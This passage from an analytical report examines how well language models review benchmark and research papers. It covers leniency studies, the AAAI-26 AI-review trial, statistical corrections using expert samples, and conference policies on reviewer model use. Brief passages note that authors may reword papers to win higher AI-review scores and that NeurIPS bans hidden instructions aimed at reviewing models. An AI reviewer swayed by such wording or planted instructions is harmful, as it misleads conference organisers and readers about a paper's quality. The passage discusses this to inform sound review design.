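There is much more evidence on models that review research papers in general, but each study measures success differently. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measures model reviews against the text of human reviews. It uses 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers on which the human reviewers largely agreed, with 6,495 reviews in total. Five models reviewed the same papers, and a program counted the scientific terms, such as the names of tasks, methods and metrics, in each part of a review.

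GPT-4o's lists of weaknesses contained 59% fewer of these terms than the human reviewers' lists. The number of terms in GPT-4o's lists rose by only 5.7% from good papers to weak ones, while the number in the human reviewers' lists rose by 50%.

A count of terms measures how much a review covers, but not whether it is right. The criticism "Half of the test questions are in the training data" contains few technical terms but could invalidate a benchmark. Still, a reviewer that criticises good and weak papers to nearly the same extent isn't much use for telling them apart. The finding also fits the leniency that Kataoka and colleagues measured on medical checklists. All five models date from 2024.

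Huang and Zhou's yardstick was the average score from human reviewers. They chose 232 ICLR 2025 submissions, spread across the scale from 1 to 10, and counted a paper as acceptable if its average was at least 6, whatever the conference decided. They tested five ways of getting a score from a model. In direct rating, the model scores one paper at a time. In the Elo method, borrowed from chess, it repeatedly picks the better of two papers, and a formula turns the wins and losses into ratings. These are the results for GPT-4o mini reading only titles and abstracts:

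| Method | Rank correlation with human scores | Share of papers below 6 that it rejected | Correct decisions | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.42 | 4.3% | 42.2% | 0.03 |
| Elo | 0.41 | 66.4% | 64.2% | 0.27 |
| Rejecting every paper | None | 100% | 60.3% | 0 |

The two methods ranked the papers equally well, but direct rating was nearly useless for deciding which papers should pass. Its scores averaged 2.1 points too high, and 97% of them fell between 6 and 8, so almost every paper passed. A correlation between a model's scores and experts' scores therefore doesn't show that the model can apply a pass mark such as BetterBench's 10.

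Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions. No method made more correct decisions than rejecting every paper would have. When they raised each method's pass mark so that it rejected the right share of papers, kappa for direct rating rose from 0.004 to 0.11, ahead of Elo's 0.08. Leniency was therefore part of the problem, and it is easy to fix if the right share is known. But a single human reviewer's kappa was 0.34, so the model also ranked the papers much less accurately than a human reviewer did.

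These models saw only abstracts or short summaries, while the human reviewers had the full text. A benchmark paper's details about annotation and grading are mostly in the parts the models didn't see. The other two models in the study, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, aren't recent either. The results are more useful as a warning about how to measure agreement than as evidence of what a current model could do with a full paper.

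Huang and Zhou also found that human scores tracked citations better than any of the five methods did. But the continued use of MMLU despite its low BetterBench score suggests that citations would be a poor measure of benchmark quality.

At least authors can't easily change human scores by polishing a paper's style. Huang and Zhou cite 2026 work by Baumann and colleagues, who had an automated system rewrite 60 ICLR papers. The changes were mostly stylistic and included no new experiments, but AI reviewers gave the rewritten papers higher scores. This supports the concern about tone raised in MEQA, though the evidence again comes from research papers in general.

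### The trials at AAAI and ICLR

AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 submissions in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. Each review cost less than a dollar, included no scores and did not replace a human reviewer.

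In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact.

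Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI system and chose whether to reply. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate all reviews more harshly than committee members do, pooling the ratings makes the AI reviews look better than they are. The survey also measures what people thought of the reviews, and an author may appreciate a detailed review that misses the paper's main flaw.

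The second yardstick was errors known to exist. The researchers had a language model insert 783 errors into published papers from the previous year's conference, one at a time, and checked whether the system's review identified each one:

| Type of planted error | Number | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
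| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |

The row for evaluations comes closest here to testing whether a model can criticise evaluation design. The system found three quarters of the evaluation errors, and much of that success came from the staged procedure. However, these were errors in how researchers tested their own work, in papers on all kinds of AI research. Nobody has reported a separate result for benchmark papers.

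Biswas and colleagues also don't compare the 75% figure with human performance, because no human reviewers read the altered papers. A language model both planted the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, so the test may favour the kinds of errors that models detect. The test also doesn't count false alarms. A review with 40 complaints is likely to catch more planted errors than one with five, and the survey suggests that the system did raise too many complaints.

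*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025 that tested a different use of models. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read human reviews and suggested how to make them clearer and more specific. The researchers chose at random which reviews would be eligible for feedback. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, but these cases came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Acceptance rates were 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

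Thakkar and colleagues' study has the strongest design of the four because it used random assignment. They measured the quality of the human reviews and showed that a model can help a reviewer write more clearly, but they didn't test whether it can find a flaw in a paper.

### Five types of judgement

How models compare with experts depends heavily on the type of judgement. The table shows the available figures side by side, but they use different measures and mostly different papers, so readers can't subtract one column from the other.

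| Type of judgement | Agreement between experts on benchmark papers | Nearest evidence on models |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of information | 95% on public availability, 80% on human performance, 54% on whether a definition exists | About 79% accuracy on medical reporting checklists |
| Internal consistency | No figure | 76% of planted correctness errors found in research papers |
| Statistical reporting | No figure | No separate figure |
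| Choice of construct | 49% on whether a definition is contested | 67% of planted "story" errors found in research papers |
| Relevance to use | 32% on how closely tasks resemble real use | 45% of planted significance errors found in research papers |

Models have the best record at checking whether a paper contains a piece of information, but even there the direct evidence on benchmark papers is weak. MEQA gives no agreement figure for its model, and DataRubrics' 26% comes from annotators who worked with the model's output. On internal consistency, BenchGuard's best single model matched 13 of 24 issues that experts had found, but those issues were in benchmark tasks, not papers. A model that can read a whole paper and its appendices at once might be better than a tired expert at noticing that two tables contradict each other, but nobody has compared models and experts on the same benchmark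 papers.

Statistical reporting is the oddest gap, since many of its questions are simple. A reader can usually tell, for example, whether researchers ran each model more than once. *Measuring what Matters* reports how many papers used statistical tests, but it lists the agreement between experts only for other questions.

The closest evidence on how well models judge a benchmark's choice of construct is only loosely related. "Story" in the AAAI test roughly means how a paper frames its problem, and an inconsistent framing is easier to catch than a consistent but badly chosen one. The arithmetic benchmark's paper could argue consistently that word problems about bakers measure mathematical reasoning, and a model would find no error in the text.

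All reviewers find it hard to judge how closely a benchmark's tasks resemble real use. Two experts agree on this 32% of the time, so a model that agreed with one expert that often would do as well as a second expert. That could mean that the model is good, or that the question is too vague for anyone to answer consistently. Researchers would have to improve the questionnaire before improving the model.

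### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison needs recent benchmark papers, because ICLR publishes its reviews and a current model may have been trained on the experts' verdicts on older papers. Some of the papers should be ones that conferences rejected. The model and the experts should get the same material, including the code repository.

At least three experts, including one who knows the subject and another who knows about measurement, should score each paper without seeing the model's output or each other's scores. They would record the passage behind each score and lock their answers before looking at the model's evidence, and could then revise. Publishing both the original and revised scores would answer Chen and colleagues' point about tired experts, because the original scores would measure agreement and the revised ones would show what the experts had missed.

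The test should also include flaws that are known to exist. Some should be natural ones that a benchmark's authors later confirmed, and the list shouldn't come only from models' own flags. Others can be planted by people, who would prepare two versions of the same paper. For the arithmetic benchmark, the pairs might look like this:

| Type of judgement | Original paper | Altered paper |
|---|---|---|
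| Presence of information | Explains how the authors measured human performance | Gives only the human score |
| Internal consistency | Has 1,000 tasks in the abstract and the results | Has 1,000 tasks in the abstract and 940 in the results |
| Statistical reporting | Reports the spread over five runs per model | Reports one run per model and ranks them just as confidently |
| Choice of construct | Claims to measure school arithmetic | Claims to measure mathematical reasoning |
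| Relevance to use | Warns that scores may not predict bookkeeping skill | Recommends the benchmark for choosing bookkeeping software |

A reviewer would get credit only for raising the problem in the altered version and not in the original, so a model couldn't succeed by flagging everything. Experts would take the same test, each seeing only one version of a paper. Their results would provide the human detection rate that the AAAI trial lacks.

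The test should include several current models from different families, with prompts fixed in advance. Each model should score every paper more than once, because a single run can be misleading. When Huang and Zhou repeated direct rating three times on the same papers, the scores had an intraclass correlation of only 0.42.

The results should include a separate Cohen's kappa for each criterion, along with the raw counts, because a model could judge licences very well and construct validity very badly, and a single average might not show the difference. To show what a good kappa would be, researchers could leave out each of the three experts in turn and compare both that expert and the model with the other two.

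Separate kappas require a fairly large sample. Suppose the true kappa on a yes/no criterion is 0.6 and both answers are equally common. With n papers, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.6/√n:

| Number of papers | Margin if both answers are equally common | Margin if one answer makes up 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | ±0.32 | ±0.57 |
| 100 | ±0.16 | ±0.28 |
| 200 | ±0.11 | ±0.20 |

The 24 benchmarks that BetterBench scored would therefore be too few, even if BetterBench had published blind scores. Choosing papers so that both answers are common makes the test more precise, but the sample then doesn't resemble a conference's submissions. In Huang and Zhou's study, kappa for the Elo method fell from 0.27 on the selected papers to 0.08 on all submissions. A second, random sample would show how the model performs in practice.

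Most of the cost would be the experts' time. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators to score one or two benchmarks a day, with drafts to help them. At that pace, three blind reviews of each of 100 benchmarks would take 150 to 300 working days. By comparison, the AAAI system reviewed papers for less than a dollar each.

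## Dividing the work between models and experts

A model can review a paper far more cheaply than an expert can, so it makes sense to give models the work that a person can check quickly and leave the rest to experts. The procedure below combines steps that different researchers have tried separately, but nobody seems to have tested the full procedure on benchmark papers.

### A combined review

| Step | What can go wrong | Who would catch it |
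|---|---|---|
| An editor chooses the rubric, prompts and model, and collects the paper, website, code and data | A file is missing, so the model reports that the benchmark has no licence | The authors, if they can see the list of files |
| The model quotes a passage for each criterion or reports that it found none | It invents a quotation | A program that searches the paper for it |
| | It misreads a passage | An expert who reads the passage |
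| | It overlooks a passage | The authors |
| The model audits the tasks, answer key and grading code | It flags a sound task | An expert who reads the flag |
| | It misses a defect | An expert who checks a random sample of unflagged tasks |
| Experts score construct validity and the disputed criteria | An expert doesn't know the subject well enough, or defers to the model | A second expert who works without seeing either verdict |
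| The authors answer | They explain away a real defect | The experts, who compare the answer with the original files |
| The editor publishes the scores and a record of the review | The benchmark changes, so the scores are out of date | Anyone who repeats the review from the record |

A criterion is disputed if two models disagree about it, if one model gives different answers on different runs, or if the authors object. Models share errors and can agree on a wrong answer, so experts should also score a random sample of the undisputed criteria. Extra votes from one model can't replace that sample. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model chose the better of two answers 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

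For construct validity, the model can still prepare the material for an expert to judge. With the arithmetic benchmark, it could quote every sentence that says the benchmark measures "mathematical reasoning" and sort the failed tasks by sentence length. An expert then decides whether the benchmark is partly a reading test. The expert should look at some tasks before seeing this material, because drafts influence experts and the model may have sorted the tasks by the wrong feature.

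Authors need a way to object to a model's review without being able to reword the paper until the model approves. NeurIPS's main track lets authors answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and report new results, but they can't revise the paper while responding, and the decision is based on the original submission. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main society for computational linguistics, gives authors codes for reporting common faults in reviews, and the person in charge of the paper judges each complaint. A benchmark review could have codes for "misread passage", "evidence in a file the model didn't open" and "criterion doesn't apply". A person should decide these appeals, since the same model would probably repeat its mistake.

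The record should include the model's exact version, the prompts, the date, the files and the experts' original scores. The name of the model's developer is not enough. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that reversing the order of two answers changed 11.7% to 14.7% of verdicts for MiniMax's models, depending on the release, and 32.0% for the small Qwen model. Those judges compared chat answers, not papers, but a reader of a benchmark score would also need to know which model produced the score.

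### Correcting a model's rate with a small expert sample

The experts' random sample has a second use. People who study benchmarks often want a rate across many papers, such as the share that report uncertainty. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a small set of trusted labels with many predictions from a model. The resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about how good the model is. For a rate, the method comes down to one line:

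corrected rate = model's rate on all papers + (experts' rate − model's rate) on the expert sample

Suppose a model finds that 60% of 1,000 benchmark papers report uncertainty. Experts and the model then both score a further random sample of 100 papers:

| | Experts: reported | Experts: not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: reported | 44 | 18 | 62 |
| Model: not reported | 4 | 34 | 38 |
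| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The model's rate on the sample is 14 points too high, so the corrected rate is 60 + (48 − 62) = 46%.

To find the standard error, count the difference between the experts and the model as −1 on 18 papers, +1 on 4 and 0 on the other 78. The variance of this difference is 0.22 − 0.14², or about 0.20. The model's own rate has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per paper, so

standard error = √(0.20/100 + 0.24/1,000) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

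The experts' 100 papers alone would give 48% with a standard error of √(0.48 × 0.52/100), or 5.0 points. The correction removed a bias of 14 points but saved very little expert labour, since the experts would have needed only about 111 papers to match the corrected estimate's precision without the model. Running the model on a million papers would barely improve that precision, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the experts' 100 papers.

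A variant does better. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes an estimate with an adjustable weight, λ, which can be written as

corrected rate = experts' rate + λ × (model's rate on all papers − model's rate on the expert sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as the experts' sample alone. Here the best value is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 46.9% with a standard error of 4.1 points. The experts would need a sample of about 146 papers to match that precision without the model. Researchers usually have to estimate λ from the same small sample, which may reduce the gain. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations in which tuning λ typically made confidence intervals 35–55%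 narrower than with λ = 1. In this example, tuning makes them only 13% narrower.

Another option is the formula given earlier for lenient models, which uses sensitivity and specificity. The model's sensitivity here is 44/48, or 92%, and its specificity is 34/52, or 65%. The formula gives a rate of 44% with a standard error of about 7.6 points, which is worse than ignoring the model. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies every error when the model is mediocre. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that for judges with a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, the formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

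Those two error rates do show which way an uncorrected rate is wrong. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a judge overstates the rate whenever the true rate is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For this model the threshold is about 81%. The real share of benchmark papers with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests is probably far below that, since the experts in *Measuring what Matters* found them in 16.0%. A model with these error rates would mark about 44% of the same papers as having them. If 95% of papers met a criterion, the same lenient model would mark only about 89% as meeting it.

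A correction may not carry over from one group of papers to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two AI models is more fragile than estimating the accuracy of one, because the judge's errors may differ between the two models. Its errors could also differ between groups of papers. If experts scored only papers from 2024, applying their correction to papers from 2026 could create a false trend, so each year needs its own expert sample.

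The sample also has to be random. If experts score only the disputed papers, the correction will reflect the model's errors on hard cases and distort the overall rate. Even with a random sample, the corrected rate estimates only what the experts would have found, so if experts often disagree on a criterion, the rate depends on which experts did the scoring.

Finally, the method corrects the rate but not the individual scores. At the error rates in the sample, about 174 of the 600 papers that the model credited with reporting uncertainty don't report it, and about 42 of the other 400 do, but the corrected rate can't be used to identify these papers.

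### How much expert work can a model save?

With the best λ and an unlimited number of papers for the model to score, the share of expert labels saved is r², where r is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the experts'. In the example, r is 0.59, so the model can save at most about 34% of the labels.

The theorem by Dorner and colleagues, mentioned in the section on circularity, limits this saving to half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

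An example shows where a limit like this comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. The judge could do this by calling every answer correct, but then r is 0 and it saves no labels. At best, it catches all 10 wrong answers and rejects 10 correct ones, so r² is 0.44 and it saves at most 44% of the labels. If the model and the judge were both right 99% of the time, the judge could save at most 49%.

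The theorem assumes that the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, and that the goal is to estimate that model's performance. Neither assumption fits a text review well. The reviewer is assessing a paper, and it can notice that the paper reports no uncertainty even if it couldn't have designed the benchmark. The limit of one half therefore needn't apply to factual criteria. If a model agreed with experts on 95% of papers, with its errors balanced and both answers equally common, r would be 0.9 and using the model could save up to 81% of the labels.

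A task audit of a benchmark for the strongest models fits the simple case more closely. If the answer key is right for 90% of the questions and the auditor judges it correctly no more than 90% of the time, the same arithmetic applies, and the auditor would save less than half of the expert work needed to estimate how many answers are wrong. Nobody has measured how often models judge construct validity correctly, so the possible saving there is unknown.

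The limit also applies only to estimating a rate. A model can save experts much more work when the aim is to find defects to repair. In the earlier example of a 500-task audit, an expert who read only the 120 flagged tasks would find 80 of the 100 defects.

### What the conferences allow

Reviewers at the main conferences can't simply adopt this procedure, and the rule for benchmark papers is the strictest. In the 2026 guidelines for its Evaluations & Datasets track, NeurIPS forbids reviewers to use any language model or AI agent, because authors submit their work in confidence and the community is still working out good practice. Reviewers do receive the automated report on the dataset's metadata, but NeurIPS tells them that it doesn't replace their professional judgement.

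For the 2026 main track, NeurIPS planned an experiment in which each reviewer could use a model supplied by the conference for some papers and no model for others. The experiment doesn't extend to the Evaluations & Datasets track, so it won't provide evidence on benchmark papers submitted there. NeurIPS also warns reviewers who use the supplied model that authors may have adjusted their wording to get a favourable response from it. The conference bans hidden instructions to models but calls such adjustments a "gray zone".

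ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had two policies on using language models in reviewing in 2026. Policy A prohibited it. Policy B let reviewers ask a model to explain parts of the paper, look for related work and polish the finished review, but not to provide a summary, strengths and weaknesses, or questions for the authors. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers. ICML had no separate rule for benchmark papers, so a Policy B reviewer could presumably ask a model where a paper describes its annotators, but not whether the annotation was good enough.

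According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 506 reviewers connected with them had broken these rules after agreeing to them.

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model, protect the confidentiality of papers and take responsibility for errors. ICLR (2025) later warned that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. ICLR's current *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires anyone who uses a model to write or edit a review to submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. This is close to the record proposed above, because the chairs can see what the reviewer thought before the model changed the text.

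*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), last approved in September 2025, requires reviewers to read the whole paper and write the argument themselves. They may use a model to paraphrase their review or help check a proof, but not to write the first draft, and they may not upload the paper or the review to a tool that doesn't preserve privacy. Neither ICLR nor ACL makes an exception for benchmark papers in these policies. However, ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to look for papers that use language models as evaluators without checking how reliable those models are, which is relevant to many benchmarks.

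These rules apply to people who review confidential submissions. They don't prevent a team from using a model to review published benchmarks, or developers from using one to check their own draft before they submit it. A conference can also run a model itself, as AAAI did.

### Should models publish scores on their own?

One argument for letting a model publish scores without an expert is that there are too many papers for experts to score, so most benchmarks would realistically get no score otherwise. ACL Rolling Review (2026) received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and describes a crisis in which submissions are growing far faster than reviewer capacity. Wang counted 5,734 benchmark papers in the first eight months of 2026. At the pace of Chen and colleagues' annotators, one or two papers a day, a single expert would need between about 2,900 and 5,700 working days to score each paper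 once. A model could do it for less than $6,000 at the price of the AAAI system.

A model can also cover more of each paper. In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a reviewer who worked under Policy B describes using a model to check whether a submission's authors had tuned the systems they compared against. This meant following details through the paper, its appendix and the papers it cited, which the reviewer used to skim when tired. A person still checked the results, so this is better evidence for using models to assist reviewers than for letting them score papers unsupervised.

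The third argument is consistency. Winata and colleagues mention anecdotes of reviewers rejecting papers for covering too few languages or having small datasets, even though a small dataset can be enough for its purpose. A model with a fixed rubric could at least apply the same criteria to every paper. But its scores may vary from run to run, as Huang and Zhou found, and any blind spot would affect every benchmark it scored.

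One objection is that people would trust model-produced scores more than they should. A design score of 11.2 looks the same whether two people agreed on it, as in BetterBench, or a model produced it in a minute. A hospital choosing an AI system might rely on the number without knowing how it was produced. A warning label would help on the original page, but people who copy the score into a slide or a ranking may leave the label out.

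Appeals are a more practical problem. Scoring 5,734 papers on 46 criteria produces about 264,000 scores. If only 5% are wrong, there are about 13,000 errors, and somebody has to handle the appeals. Developers have a reason to appeal when a score is too low but not when it is too high. Correcting only the errors they report would push the published scores upwards, even if every correction was right. Random checks by experts would catch errors in both directions, but the scoring would then no longer be unsupervised.

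The last objection is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Experts who always start from a model's findings may become worse at noticing what it missed. None of the studies described here measured this, so it is a conjecture. If deskilling does occur, it would also undermine the statistical correction, which depends on experts who can score a paper well without help.

The arguments for speed and coverage are convincing for facts a reader can check, but much weaker for overall ratings and construct validity. For the arithmetic benchmark, a model could immediately publish the licence, the number of people who checked the answers and any mismatch between the task counts in the abstract and the results. Each entry would link to the relevant passage and note that no expert has checked it. The entry for whether the benchmark measures mathematical reasoning should stay blank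 until an expert has scored it.
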